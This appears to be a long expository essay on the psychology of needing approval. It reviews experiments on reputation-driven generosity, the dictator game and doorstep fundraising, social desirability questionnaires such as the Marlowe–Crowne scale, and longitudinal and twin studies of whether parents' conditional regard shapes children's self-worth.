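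Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| | No payment | Payment of about $7 | Payment they could give to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The model can explain these results if women care more than men about seeming compassionate, which would give them a higher *w*. But that is an assumption, and the figures Bénabou and Tirole cite don't measure how much men or women cared about their image.

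The model also leaves open why *w* is above zero. Bénabou and Tirole allow that a good reputation may be useful, for example by making someone a more attractive partner, or that people may simply enjoy esteem and dislike shame. Evidence that payment spoils the signal therefore shows that people care what others infer about them, but not why they care.

### Working harder when others will hear about it

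An experiment at Princeton University tested the model's two main predictions, that people do more good in public and that paying them to do good is less effective there. For up to five minutes, 161 undergraduates could earn money for a charity by pressing the X and Z keys alternately. Each of the first 200 pairs of presses earned a cent, and later pairs earned less and less. The experimenters randomly chose which students would receive a personal payment equal to their donation. They also randomly chose which students would have to tell the other participants afterwards how much they had raised and whether they had earned money for themselves.

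Students working for the American Red Cross, which most of their fellow students viewed favourably, pressed the following number of pairs on average.

| | No personal payment | Personal payment |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 517 | 737 |
| Public | 900 | 814 |

Having an audience raised unpaid effort by almost three-quarters. Payment raised effort in private but not in public, where effort fell slightly, possibly by chance. Tiredness doesn't explain why payment failed to raise effort in public, because another group of students averaged 1,290 pairs when the experimenters offered them large bonuses.

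Other students pressed keys for the National Rifle Association, which was unpopular on campus. When they weren't paid, they pressed few whether or not they had an audience. This suggests that the Red Cross group wanted to look generous, and not only good at the task.

A strategic account can explain all of this. The observers attended the same university and might later become friends, partners or colleagues. Bénabou and Tirole describe a similar pattern in Switzerland, where postal voting made it easier to vote but harder for neighbours to see who had voted. According to research by Patricia Funk, overall turnout didn't rise, and it fell in small communities. A reputation as a good citizen is likely to be most useful in those communities, although people there may also feel more ashamed of losing it.

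Public recognition can also be unpleasant. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, developed a way to put a monetary value on recognition and used it in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. Recognition led people to do more in every experiment, but high performers gained from it while low performers lost. *Replication Report* reproduced the results of the experiment in which classroom, laboratory and online participants worked at a task.

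The amount someone would pay for recognition shows how much it matters to her, but not why she wants it. She might pay $10 to have others hear of her success because she enjoys their admiration, or because she expects to make useful contacts.

### Paying to escape a stranger's opinion

A strategic person should give up nothing to keep a stranger's good opinion if no later benefit is possible. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested this in *What you don't know won't hurt me* with the dictator game, in which one person divides money with an anonymous receiver who must accept the division. Students at Carnegie Mellon University divided $10. Before the receiver heard anything about the game, the experimenters gave the student a new option to leave with $9, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

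Leaving with $9 makes no sense for someone who cares only about how much each person gets. A selfish student could stay and keep all $10, and a generous one could stay, keep $9 and give the receiver $1. Yet 20 of the 61 students left, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to share.

Dana and colleagues also ran a version in which the receiver would never learn about the game, even if the student stayed in it. Any gift arrived as an extra payment for an earlier task, with a note thanking the receiver for taking part. Only 1 of 24 students left this game, although the decision was just as difficult and the offer was the same. This makes it less likely that students took the offer in the original game just to escape a difficult decision, or because they thought the experimenters expected it. The experimenters could also see each student's choice in both versions, so a wish to impress them doesn't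 easily explain the difference.

The students' choices depended on whether the receiver would know about the money. Suppose a student thinks the receiver expects $5, and each dollar short of that bothers her as much as losing 50 cents. Keeping all $10 is then worth $7.50 to her, and sharing equally is worth $5. Leaving is worth the full $9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the money expects nothing.

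But the experiment doesn't separate wanting the receiver's approval from minding the receiver's disappointment. A student might hate to think that the receiver felt cheated, even if the receiver blamed bad luck rather than the student. Dana and colleagues describe the motive both as a wish not to appear selfish and as a wish to do what others expect.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, found similar avoidance outside the laboratory. Their fundraisers visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting for either a local children's hospital or a little-known hurricane research centre in another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before giving the time of the visit, and some flyers had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

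About 41% of households opened the door when they had no warning. The plain flyer reduced that share by roughly a tenth, and the flyer with the box by roughly a quarter. The plain flyer didn't change how many households gave, but the one with the box cut the number by about a third. Almost all the lost donations were $10 or less. People who wanted to give but disliked talking on the doorstep could have donated by post or online, yet only one household did.

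DellaVigna and colleagues used a model of these choices to estimate that refusing in person felt as bad as losing about $3.80 when the visitor was collecting for the children's hospital, and $1.40 when it was the research centre. They calculated that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. Unlike the fall in giving, these estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

The fundraisers were mostly students whom the residents were unlikely to meet again. On the strategic account, residents might still have worried that neighbours would hear about a refusal, especially one involving a well-known local hospital. But about a tenth of the households that could tick the box did so, leaving a refusal on the front door for the fundraiser and perhaps the neighbours to see. These people seem to have cared more about avoiding a face-to-face refusal than about protecting their reputation.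 Some may have feared disapproval, while others may have felt sorry for the student.

### When the observer is oneself

People might also do good deeds to maintain a good opinion of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole point out that their model works as well if the observer is the person's future self. Someone who gives blood will remember that she gave, but may forget exactly why. Later she judges what kind of person she is from what she did, much as a stranger would. This is self-signalling, and *w* is the weight she gives to that later judgment.

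This view could explain why people try to look good even when nobody can identify them. Bénabou and Tirole cite an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people on what mattered to them in a car. Respondents ranked environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom, but thought their neighbours' priorities were the reverse.

Self-signalling could also explain why people avoid inconvenient facts. In two experiments by the economist Zachary Grossman and a co-author, people could find out how a choice that benefited them would affect someone else. Many looked only after they had chosen, and some paid not to know. People who cared only about money would not pay to stay ignorant, and people who cared only about the other person would look before choosing. But someone who wants to take the money and still think well of herself has a reason to avoid finding out before she chooses,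 even if she has to pay to do so.

Self-signalling fits the version of Ruth who has kept her father's standard. It might also explain why 13 of the 24 students in Dana and colleagues' private game planned to give something, although kindness would explain that too.

Concern for self-image doesn't explain the quiet exits nearly as well. If students left so that they wouldn't have to see themselves as selfish, leaving should have been just as attractive in the private game, because they would have remembered keeping the $10 in either version. Self-image may have influenced how much they gave, but whether they left depended on what the receiver would know.

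### A rule learned where reputations last

Dana and colleagues suggest that people care about appearing fair because it usually helps them cooperate and avoid punishment. The concern becomes automatic, so they can't turn it off in the rare situations where it does them no good. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that most people wouldn't pick their nose in view of a passing train, even though they will never see the passengers again.

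If the response is automatic, even a picture of eyes might trigger it. Research on "watching eyes" tests this by showing people such pictures while they decide whether to give, pay or cheat. The results for generosity are mixed among both adults and children. Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) combined seven dictator-game studies with 887 participants. The pictures didn't reliably increase the average gift, but increased the odds of giving something by 39%. If half of people would give something without the eyes, about 58% would give with them.

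Larger analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues found that pictures of eyes had no reliable effect on either how much people gave or whether they gave anything. According to the British Psychological Society, the analysis of average amounts combined 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and the analysis of whether people gave combined 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants. Lennon, Grant and Montrose (2017) also found no increase in a field experiment, reported in *Stylized and Photographic Eye Images Do Not Increase Charitable Donations*.

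The evidence for a watching-eyes effect is stronger for antisocial behaviour than for generosity. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) objects that a meta-analysis that found no effect on generosity left out real-world research such as his own study involving coffee. He accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games, but thinks it may be real and useful in some everyday settings, and argues that more laboratory games won't settle whether it is.

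Even if a poster reliably made people behave better, that would be weak evidence about whether they want approval for its own sake. A poster can't approve of anyone, so a person who wanted only real approval would have no reason to behave better in front of it. An effect would suggest that people respond automatically to signs of an audience, perhaps because they expect punishment. If there is no effect, the reason may be that people can tell a poster from a person.

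The quiet exits are harder to explain if people seek approval only for what it brings. The students knew that the receiver couldn't identify or punish them, and they still gave up a tenth of the money to keep the receiver from finding out. This would fit the strategic view only if they had misunderstood the instructions or feared that someone in the room would discover their choice. The Chicago results also count against that view, but less decisively, because neighbours and future visits leave more room for hidden benefits.

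A rule of thumb can explain both results, but that explanation is no longer clearly different from wanting approval for its own sake. If a student still minds the receiver's opinion when she knows it can have no consequences, the usefulness of approval explains how she came to care, but she no longer cares in order to gain something. Allport made a similar point about motives that persist after the original reasons for them are gone. Repeated games could help distinguish the two explanations, but Dana and colleagues' students made the choice only once. After many such games, someone following a rule of thumb might gradually learn to ignore an anonymous receiver, whereas someone who cared directly about the receiver's opinion should go on minding it.

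## Whether questionnaires measure a need for approval

To find out who would still care about an anonymous receiver's opinion, researchers need to measure how much approval matters to each person. Asking people directly may be unreliable, because Leary's experiments suggest that many who say they don't care about approval are wrong. In 1960 the American psychologists Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a questionnaire meant to measure this need indirectly. Psychologists still use it, although they continue to disagree about what it measures.

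### Claiming improbable virtues

*A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (Crowne and Marlowe, 1960) presents 33 statements to mark true or false. Eighteen describe virtues that few people have, such as never having intensely disliked anyone, or having table manners at home as good as in a restaurant. The other fifteen describe faults that most people share, such as sometimes enjoying gossip, or having pretended to be ill to get out of something. A person gets a point for each virtue she claims and each fault she denies.

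Hardly anyone is as good as a score of 30 implies, so someone with that score is probably exaggerating. Crowne and Marlowe reasoned that people exaggerate their virtues because they want others to think well of them. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Crowne (1983) therefore calls the scale an "indirect measure of need for approval".

An earlier scale by Allen Edwards used statements about psychological symptoms, so a student who truthfully reported sleeping well could seem to be trying to make a good impression. For their own scale, Crowne and Marlowe chose statements that had little to do with mental health. Among 120 students, the two scales correlated at only .35. The new scale gave consistent results: when 31 students took it twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at .89.

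But the virtues may be more common than the scale assumes. The 120 students averaged 13.7 points, so they gave the flattering answer to about 42% of the statements. Some of these answers may be true, since a careful person might always check the car before a long trip. A score of 20, about one standard deviation above average, could come from someone who wants to look good or from someone who is conscientious and slow to anger.

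One statement in Crowne and Marlowe's questionnaire is almost directly about approval. It says that the person sometimes finds it hard to go on working without encouragement. Crowne and Marlowe classed this as a common fault, so people get a point for denying it. Someone who admits to needing encouragement therefore gets a lower score for need for approval than if they had denied it.

### What high scorers did

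Crowne and Marlowe then tested whether high scorers also sought approval outside the questionnaire, and collected the results in their 1964 book *The Approval Motive*. In one experiment, students did a long, dull task that involved packing spools. *Social desirability, evaluative feedback, and concept attainment* (Barry, 1974) reports that high scorers described the task more favourably afterwards. This is weak evidence of a wider motive because, as on the questionnaire, the students were telling a psychologist something pleasant.

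Verbal conditioning experiments, which tested whether small signs of approval changed what people said, are more convincing. *Need for Approval and the Effects of Normative and Competitive Incentives* (Brown, 1973) describes three of them. In the first, the experimenter nodded and murmured "mm-hm" whenever a student said a plural noun. High scorers said more plural nouns than low scorers, but the groups didn't differ when the experimenter gave no sign of approval. The second found the same for favourable remarks about oneself. In the third, students watched someone else receive approval for using "I" and "we", and only the high scorers then used these words more.

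Students have little reason to say plural nouns except to earn the experimenter's nod. But they also learn from the nod that they are doing what the experimenter wants, and high scorers may have been keener to do the task correctly. The experiments on social deprivation suggested that children may likewise have treated an adult's "good" as information.

Brown also describes an experiment in which an adult said "good" when children aged 7 to 12 used hostile verbs. Children who scored high on a separate children's scale of need for approval learned to use more of these verbs, while those who scored low didn't. Children who need approval usually avoid expressing hostility, so the high scorers seem to have followed what this particular adult approved of, even when it conflicted with ordinary good manners.

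High scorers also conformed more when a majority gave a wrong answer. In a second *This Week's Citation Classic*, from 1991, Crowne recalls a woman who had gone along with nearly everything. When the researchers asked her about it, she cheerfully agreed and said, "That's teamwork, isn't it?"

### Avoiding disapproval

In 1963 Bonnie Strickland and Crowne found that patients who scored high on a need-for-approval questionnaire left psychotherapy earlier than other patients. Their therapists also rated them as more defensive and less improved. Hampton (1968), in *Client's Need for Approval as a Factor Affecting Process and Outcome*, notes that Lamb and Fretz replicated the finding on early departure in 1964. Patients who wanted a therapist's approval might instead be expected to attend faithfully and try to be good patients.

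Strickland and Crowne proposed that people who need approval find therapy threatening because it requires them to reveal their faults, so they may leave before the therapist can think badly of them. But the therapists also tended to like high scorers less (*r* = −.35, not statistically significant), and some patients may have left because they sensed this.

Hampton's results gave the explanation little support. He compared 12 high-scoring and 14 low-scoring students in counselling and found no reliable difference in how deeply they explored their problems or how much they improved. Therapists rated 3 of 9 high scorers and 4 of 12 low scorers as highly defensive, a third in each case. Hampton also asked students in a psychology class where they would go with an emotional problem. Those who said they would see a counsellor or psychologist had higher average scores than those who said they would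 go nowhere, the opposite of what he had predicted. Perhaps they thought seeking help was the answer a psychologist would approve of.

Other experiments fit avoidance of disapproval better. When Efran and Boylin let people choose their part in a group discussion, high scorers more often took a minor role, which offered less chance of praise but also less risk of criticism. In a dart-throwing game, high scorers tended to throw from a middle distance. Brown points out that standing very close might invite ridicule and standing very far away might look boastful. At a day camp, boys with high scores on a similar questionnaire tried less often to achieve things that would win adults' recognition, and gave up sooner.

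Some psychologists concluded that the scale measures only defensiveness, a tendency to shut out or deny whatever threatens one's self-esteem. Jacobson and Ford (1966) found that high scorers were no more sensitive to subtle social cues, although people seeking approval should be. Ford and Hersen (1967) found that high scorers blamed themselves less after failing.

Barry tried to settle the dispute by giving students puzzles with either approving or disapproving feedback. If high scorers on the questionnaire wanted approval, they should have solved the puzzles more efficiently when they received it. Instead, they were less efficient than the other groups, possibly because the approval distracted them. Barry had also planned to compare how quickly they answered with and without approval, but couldn't create a neutral condition.

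Crowne partly accepted the critics' argument. By 1991 he thought high scorers had fragile self-esteem and were protecting themselves as well as seeking approval. A lasting disposition to avoid disapproval still counts as a need for approval, but it may persist for a different reason. Like the dogs that kept jumping, someone who leaves therapy before her therapist can criticise her never finds out whether she could have borne the criticism.

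### Fooling others and fooling oneself

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided flattering answers into two kinds: impression management, which is a deliberate attempt to look good to others, and self-deceptive enhancement, which is an inflated view of oneself that the person believes. His Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding has 20 statements for each. The impression-management statements ask about people's conduct, such as whether they gossip or obey laws even when they wouldn't be caught breaking them, while the self-deception statements cover things like confidence in their memory and control over events. People answer on a seven-point scale, and only the most extreme flattering answers earn points.

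The division corresponds roughly to the two Ruths. The Ruth who wants her tutors' approval has a reason to manage their impression of her, while the Ruth who has kept her father's standard may need to believe that she meets it, whoever reads her answers. The Marlowe–Crowne scale measures some of both tendencies, so a total score can't be used to tell the two Ruths apart.

If Paulhus is right, anonymity should reduce impression management but leave self-deception largely unchanged. Such a reduction would not by itself show a need for approval, because a person might manage impressions only to get something else. A job applicant who claims never to gossip may want the job and not care what the interviewer thinks of her once she is hired.

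### Perhaps high scorers really are better behaved

Both of Paulhus's categories assume that high scorers exaggerate. In 1983, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa argued that many high scorers were describing themselves accurately. They compared people's descriptions of their own personalities with their spouses' descriptions of them. If high scorers had exaggerated, adjusting their answers for social desirability should have brought the two descriptions closer together, but it generally didn't.

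Psychologists debate whether scores on social desirability scales reflect a way of answering (style) or a real trait (substance). Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, note that a meta-analysis by Connelly and Chang found both in the Balanced Inventory, but more substance than style. However, the meta-analysis relied on ratings by people who knew the participants, and friends and spouses may exaggerate too.

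Lanz and colleagues therefore compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They pooled 41 samples totalling 8,980 people who had completed a social desirability scale and played a game in which they could benefit others, such as the dictator game. The table shows how scores correlated with generous or cooperative choices, after correction for measurement error.

| Studies or scale | Samples | Correlation |
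|---|---|---|
| All studies | 41 | .04 |
| Imaginary money | 9 | .07 |
| Real money | 29 | .02 |
| Marlowe–Crowne scale | 13 | .03 |
| Impression management | 6 | .07 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement | 6 | .03 |

Lanz and colleagues reasoned that the correlation should be positive if high scorers were truly more virtuous and negative if they were exaggerating. It was close to zero, so they concluded that the scales probably measure a mixture of virtue and exaggeration, and advised researchers to stop using them.

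But a scale that measured just exaggeration would correlate negatively with giving only if stingy people exaggerated more than generous people. Suppose two people give $5 and two give nothing, and one person in each pair exaggerates. Exaggerators and non-exaggerators both give $2.50 on average, so the scale would have no correlation with giving. The near-zero result is therefore stronger evidence that high scorers aren't unusually generous than that they don't exaggerate.

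They might still be virtuous in other ways. Some Marlowe–Crowne statements are about helping people, but others concern manners, temper or honesty. Lanz and colleagues cite research by Zettler and others (2015) in which people with high impression-management scores cheated less. Yet Barry reports that Lanyon and Drotar (1968) found that people with high Marlowe–Crowne scores would cheat to please an experimenter who pressed them to. A consistently honest person would refuse in both situations, whereas someone who wanted approval might cheat only when the experimenter favoured it. The studies used different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows why a test of approval-seeking should sometimes reward bad behaviour with approval.

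The results for real and imaginary money fit exaggeration slightly better than virtue, because high scorers were a little more generous when the money was imaginary. Müller and Moshagen (2019) asked 460 people to make both kinds of choice. People with high impression-management scores showed a larger gap between imaginary and real giving, but they also cheated less in another task, so they may have exaggerated their generosity while describing their honesty accurately.

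None of these comparisons tests the need for approval well. If high scorers want approval, they should be more generous than low scorers mainly when someone is watching. Lanz and colleagues found similar correlations in studies conducted offline (.04) and online (.02). But participants in a laboratory may also be anonymous to one another, so the offline studies didn't necessarily have an audience.

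### Asking people directly

Other questionnaires, such as the Martin–Larsen Approval Motivation Scale, include statements about approval itself. Some describe changing one's opinions to please others or behaving as people expect in order to be liked. Saying that one would rather be oneself than be well thought of lowers the score. These statements describe seeking approval more directly than claims about table manners do, although someone who agrees with them may want to be liked for practical reasons.

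The Fear of Negative Evaluation scale, which David Watson and Ronald Friend published in 1969, contains statements about dreading criticism and disapproval. Mark Leary's 1983 short version includes one about worrying what people will think even when it makes no difference. That statement comes close to testing whether someone cares about approval for its own sake, but a person may agree with it because she worries about consequences she knows are unlikely. Someone who fears criticism may also have little desire for praise. Questionnaires on sociotropy, or heavy dependence on others' acceptance, also rely on people's reports of their own concerns.

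All these direct scales require people to recognise and admit the need, which is difficult where people admire independence. Suppose Ruth's need for approval is 8 and her sister's is 4. If Ruth admits to only half of hers and her sister admits to all of hers, both will score 4. If people with the strongest need also hide the largest share of it, they may even score below people who need approval less.

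The Marlowe–Crowne scale has the opposite problem, because it counts denial as evidence of the need. If Ruth admits that she needs encouragement, she would tend to score higher on the Martin–Larsen scale and lower on the Marlowe–Crowne scale. Giving people both questionnaires could help identify those who deny the need. Researchers have tried something similar with anxiety. Barry describes a 1967 study by Boor and Schill in which low reported anxiety was associated with better performance on a coding task only after the researchers excluded people with high Marlowe–Crowne scores, who may have been denying their anxiety.

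The same procedure is less useful for measuring the need for approval. Someone with a high Marlowe–Crowne score who reports little need for approval may be denying it, or may be well behaved and indifferent to what others think. Crowne also objects to excluding high scorers because he regards their flattering self-descriptions as part of their personality. In his view, excluding these people biases the sample and doesn't reveal a "real person" underneath.

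### What a behavioural measure would need

*Self-esteem and the need for social approval* (1972) describes an experiment that measured approval-seeking without asking people what they want. Participants rated a fictitious person, either anonymously or believing that the person would see the rating and then meet them. The difference between anonymous and visible ratings showed how much participants sought approval. The results supported the prediction that people with low or high self-esteem would seek it more than those with moderate self-esteem, although there were other possible explanations for the low group's results.

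Unlike the Marlowe–Crowne scale, this comparison can distinguish kindness from a need for approval, because a truly kind person would rate the other person kindly in both conditions. But the participants expected to meet the person they had rated, and a friendly rating might have made that meeting easier. To rule out such practical benefits, a study would need an observer whom participants will never meet and who can't identify them or affect what happens to them.

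Comparing groups also doesn't show how much any one person needs approval. For that, the same person would have to make choices both with and without an observer, and the difference between two imperfect measurements is less reliable than either. Suppose each measurement has a reliability of .80, meaning that repeating it would give scores that correlated at .80, and that observed and unobserved choices correlate at .60 across people. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is

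(.80 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .50

Averaging the difference over four comparable sessions would raise its reliability to about .80. A single round of the dictator game would therefore be a poor way to tell whether Ruth needs approval more than her sister does.

Participants should also have to give something up for approval, because choosing a compliment over nothing shows only a slight preference for being liked. In some rounds the observer should approve of a choice that the participant considers wrong or pointless, to separate a wish for approval from a wish to do well by one's own standard. The experimenter shouldn't be able to see individual choices, since participants who need approval may otherwise do what they think the experimenter wants.

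## Whether conditional regard causes the need or only accompanies it

Even a perfect measure of Ruth's need for approval wouldn't show that her father caused it. People who describe their parents' regard as conditional tend to have self-worth that depends on success or approval, with an average correlation of .29 in Haines and Schutte's analysis. At least four explanations fit that correlation, each implying a different history for Ruth, and more than one may be true.

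- Parents shape children. Her father was warm only after high marks, and she learned to judge herself the same way.
- Children's traits evoke their parents' behaviour. She was an anxious child who kept asking how she had done, and her father fell into the habit of reacting to her marks.
- Parents and children share genes. Her father judges everyone by results, including himself. She inherited the same disposition and would have developed it in another family.
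- Insecure people see or remember conditions that others wouldn't. Her father was about equally warm every evening, but she noticed only the cool ones.

Researchers have several ways to narrow these down.

| Design | What it helps to exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of the same children over several years | The child's earlier self-esteem as the whole explanation | Shared genes and lasting habits of perception |
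| Comparing each child with herself at other times | Anything with a constant influence, such as temperament | Passing moods, and the effects of parenting that never varies |
| Comparing identical and fraternal twin children | Some genetic influences | Experiences and perceptions that only one twin has |
| Comparing the children of adult twins | Genes that parents pass on | Children's influence on their parents |
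| Random assignment | All three alternatives to parental influence | Effects that take years to develop |

### Whose account of the parent

Biased perception could produce most of the correlation even if parents' behavior had no effect. If sensitivity to rejection correlates at .5 with people's reports of conditional approval from their parents, and at .5 with how much their self-worth depends on success, that alone would make the two measures correlate at .25 (.5 × .5).

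Memory adds to the problem when people describe their childhoods years later, as in the burnout survey by Brueckmann and colleagues. *Maternal parenting and the development of adolescent self‐esteem* (Lim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of adult twins in which genes influenced how much affection people remembered getting from their parents. The parents may have treated the twins differently, but people's dispositions may also affect what they recall.

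Asking children about the present avoids relying on their memory, but their answers still depend on how they interpret their parents' behavior. *The Process Linking Child-Invested Contingent Self-Esteem and Conditional Regard* (Steffgen, Otterpohl and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which parents' and adolescents' reports of affection withdrawn over schoolwork correlated at only .28. The adolescents aren't necessarily the ones who are wrong. A mother might leave the room to avoid saying something hurtful about a bad mark, and her son might take this as a loss of love.

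Self-determination theorists could reply that a child who feels conditionally loved suffers whether or not the parent meant the love to be conditional. That is a reasonable claim about the child's experience, but it weakens the claim that parents' conditional regard causes the need for approval. If Ruth would have felt conditionally loved by almost any father, a different upbringing might have changed little.

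### Following children over time

In *What if parental love is conditional …?*, Brueckmann, Teuber and colleagues (2023) twice measured conditional regard and how much self-esteem depended on success. Their sample was 587 German pupils with an average age of 13 and a half, whom they grouped by the level, stability and contingency of their self-esteem. Between 5% and 7% had high, stable self-esteem that depended little on success ("optimal-secure"), while around 40% had low, unstable self-esteem that depended heavily on it ("low-insecure").

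Pupils who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of conditional negative regard had 8 times the odds of being in the low-insecure group rather than the optimal-secure group. If those odds were even for one pupil, they would be 8 to 1 for a pupil who scored a point higher. For conditional positive regard, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.6. The figure of 8 is very imprecise. The optimal-secure group contained only 30 to 40 pupils, and the standard error is compatible with any factor from about 1.7 to 38.

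The researchers describe this as a strong negative influence of conditional regard on the development of self-esteem, but the design can't support that claim. The two surveys were only six weeks apart, and about 98% of the pupils in the low-insecure group stayed in it. With so few pupils changing groups, the study mostly shows which pupils reported conditional regard, not what happened to them afterwards. The researchers had also expected to find pupils with high but insecure self-esteem, which they thought positive regard might produce, but no such group appeared.

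A longer study in China tested influence in both directions. Tang, Novin and colleagues (2024), in *Parental psychological control and children's self-esteem*, surveyed 447 children aged 8 to 13 once a year for three years. About half had a persistent pattern of defying adults. Psychological control is broader than conditional regard. Besides withdrawing love, it includes shaming children, making them feel guilty and dismissing their opinions.

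Among children who started with the same self-esteem, those whose mothers were one standard deviation more controlling had self-esteem 0.17 standard deviations lower a year later. Low self-esteem also predicted more control by mothers the following year, though less strongly (−.10). Fathers' control predicted lower self-esteem a year later (−.12), but the link from low self-esteem to fathers' later control (−.06) could have been due to chance. *Self-esteem mediates longitudinal associations from adolescent perceptions of parenting to adjustment* likewise reports that, among 917 high-school students surveyed yearly for three years, perceived parenting and emotional or behavioural problems each predicted later changes in the other.

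Such results can still come from lasting differences between children. Suppose that every year Li has a controlling mother and low self-esteem, while Mei has a relaxed mother and high self-esteem. The mothers' behavior could explain the difference between the girls, but so could genes or a tendency to answer questionnaires gloomily. A stricter analysis compares Li only with herself, checking whether her self-esteem drops below its usual level after a year in which her mother was more controlling than usual.

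When Tang and colleagues did this, they found no link within children in either direction, although children whose mothers were usually more controlling tended to have lower self-esteem (a correlation of −.53). The lack of a link within children is weak evidence against parental influence, because the study had at most a 30% chance of detecting effects of the size it estimated. *The Role of Self-Esteem in Parent–Child Conflict and Problematic Smartphone Use* cautions that in research on family conflict, too, links that seem to run both ways over time may partly reflect stable differences between adolescents.

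Comparing children with themselves over time also cannot detect harm from parenting that stays constant. If Li's mother has been equally controlling since Li was two, there is no unusual year to examine. Any harm would be part of Li's usual level of self-esteem, which the analysis sets aside.

Measuring a mother's views on affection before birth avoids one of these difficulties, since an unborn child can't have provoked them. In *Maternal prenatal conditional regard orientation and postnatal controlling behaviour*, Assor, Buhnick-Atzil and colleagues (2020) asked pregnant women how far they favoured using conditional regard to promote achievement. The researchers then examined how the mothers treated their toddlers and, three years after that, how helplessly the children coped with failure. According to Steffgen and colleagues, the women's views in pregnancy correlated at .30 with the conditional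 regard observed later. So some of this behaviour comes from the parent and not the child. But the behaviour could still come from genes that the child shares, and helplessness after failure isn't the same as needing approval.

### Parents whose own worth depends on the child

If children don't fully explain why parents make affection conditional, something about the parents must help explain it. Steffgen and colleagues tested one possible factor, how much a mother's self-esteem depends on her child's achievements, with 221 German mothers and their children, most aged 13 or 14. The mothers responded to statements such as "My child's failures can make me feel ashamed". They also reported how angry a poor grade would make them and whether they withdrew affection over schoolwork.

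Mothers who staked more of their self-esteem on the child reported withdrawing more affection (β = .46), and their children in turn perceived more withdrawal (.28). Anger partly accounted for the mothers' withdrawal. Those who staked more self-esteem expected to be angrier about a poor grade (.36), and angrier mothers withdrew more affection (.23). Anger made no difference among mothers who said they could control it. Steffgen and colleagues conclude that parents sometimes withdraw affection deliberately to improve marks and sometimes do so because they feel threatened. A parent who feels threatened might withdraw affection even while knowing that it does no good.

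The mothers answered all these questions at the same time, and only about one in eight of the invited families took part. An experiment by Ng and colleagues, described by Steffgen and colleagues, gives stronger evidence about mothers' immediate reactions. Mothers smiled, laughed and spoke warmly less often after their child failed at something, and the drop was larger in mothers whose self-esteem depended on the child. Such mothers also seem to convey what they value. In *Raising trophy kids* (2015), a study of 184 mothers, adolescents whose mothers' self-esteem depended more on them felt more encouraged to pursue extrinsic goals, such as wealth and status.

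These findings make the parental explanation more plausible by showing why a parent would make affection conditional, but they support the genetic explanation just as much. A mother whose self-worth depends on success might make her affection conditional and also pass on genes that make her daughter's self-worth depend on success. The mother's conditional affection and the daughter's self-worth would then be correlated even if the affection had no effect.

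### Twins and their children

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences between them. It doesn't measure how much of one person's trait comes from genes, and it can change with circumstances. If every family treated children identically, for example, heritability would be higher.

Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share all the genes that vary between people, while fraternal twins share half of them on average. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any greater resemblance between identical twins should come from the additional genes they share. Among Lim and colleagues' 13-year-olds, self-esteem correlated at .43 between identical twins and .29 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 28%, and a fuller model gave 22%. In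 that model, environments that made twins alike accounted for another 19% of the variation in self-esteem. The remaining 59% came from influences that made twins in the same home differ, including measurement error.

Self-esteem should be less stable when it is contingent, but its stability also appears to be heritable. Neiss, Sedikides and Stevenson gave questionnaires to 183 pairs of British twins aged 10 to 19 (*Genetic Influences on Level and Stability of Self-Esteem*). Genes accounted for about 45% of the differences in how stable the twins felt their self-esteem was, and their shared home environment for about 3%. About two-thirds of the genetic influence on stability was separate from the genetic influence on the level of self-esteem. But the sample was small, and the estimated heritability of level fell from 47% to 19% in three months, a drop that Neiss and colleagues attributed to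 chance.

The figure of 3% counts against the idea that a conditional home makes every child in it equally insecure, but it doesn't rule out parental influence. Conditional regard could be part of what makes siblings different, for example if a father reacts more to one daughter's marks than to her sister's, or reacts equally to both but only one daughter minds.

To find out whether genes explain the link between parenting and self-esteem, Lim and colleagues followed 1,524 German twins from age 13 to 15. The twins rated their mother's warmth and psychological control. After adjusting for self-esteem at 13 and for overlapping influences of genes and the shared home, the researchers found that control at 13 predicted lower self-esteem at 15 (β = −.17). They also found a genetic correlation of −.68 between control and later self-esteem.

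The second number looks much larger than the first, but it measures something else. A genetic correlation shows how far the genetic influences on two traits overlap, however weak those influences are. Genes accounted for only 14% of the differences in perceived control and 24% of those in later self-esteem, so their contribution to the ordinary correlation is

−.68 × √.14 × √.24 ≈ −.12

The ordinary correlation between control and self-esteem was −.14. Influences that differed between twins contributed about −.06, and the shared home about +.04. On these estimates, genes could explain most of the small link. An irritable girl, for instance, might provoke more control, or perceive more of it, and also think less of herself. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the genetic correlation from −1.00 to −.08.

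The effect of −.17 depends on Lim and colleagues' assumption that whatever links control and self-esteem within twin pairs is the effect of parenting. The link could instead come from some other experience that only one twin had, such as a miserable year at school that made her see both her mother and herself more harshly. A model based on this explanation fits the data equally well.

The evidence that parents have an effect is stronger for maternal warmth, which predicted higher self-esteem two years later (β = .28). The genetic correlation (.20) could have been due to chance. By the same calculation as before, the shared home contributed about .13 to the ordinary correlation of .30, and genes contributed about .06.

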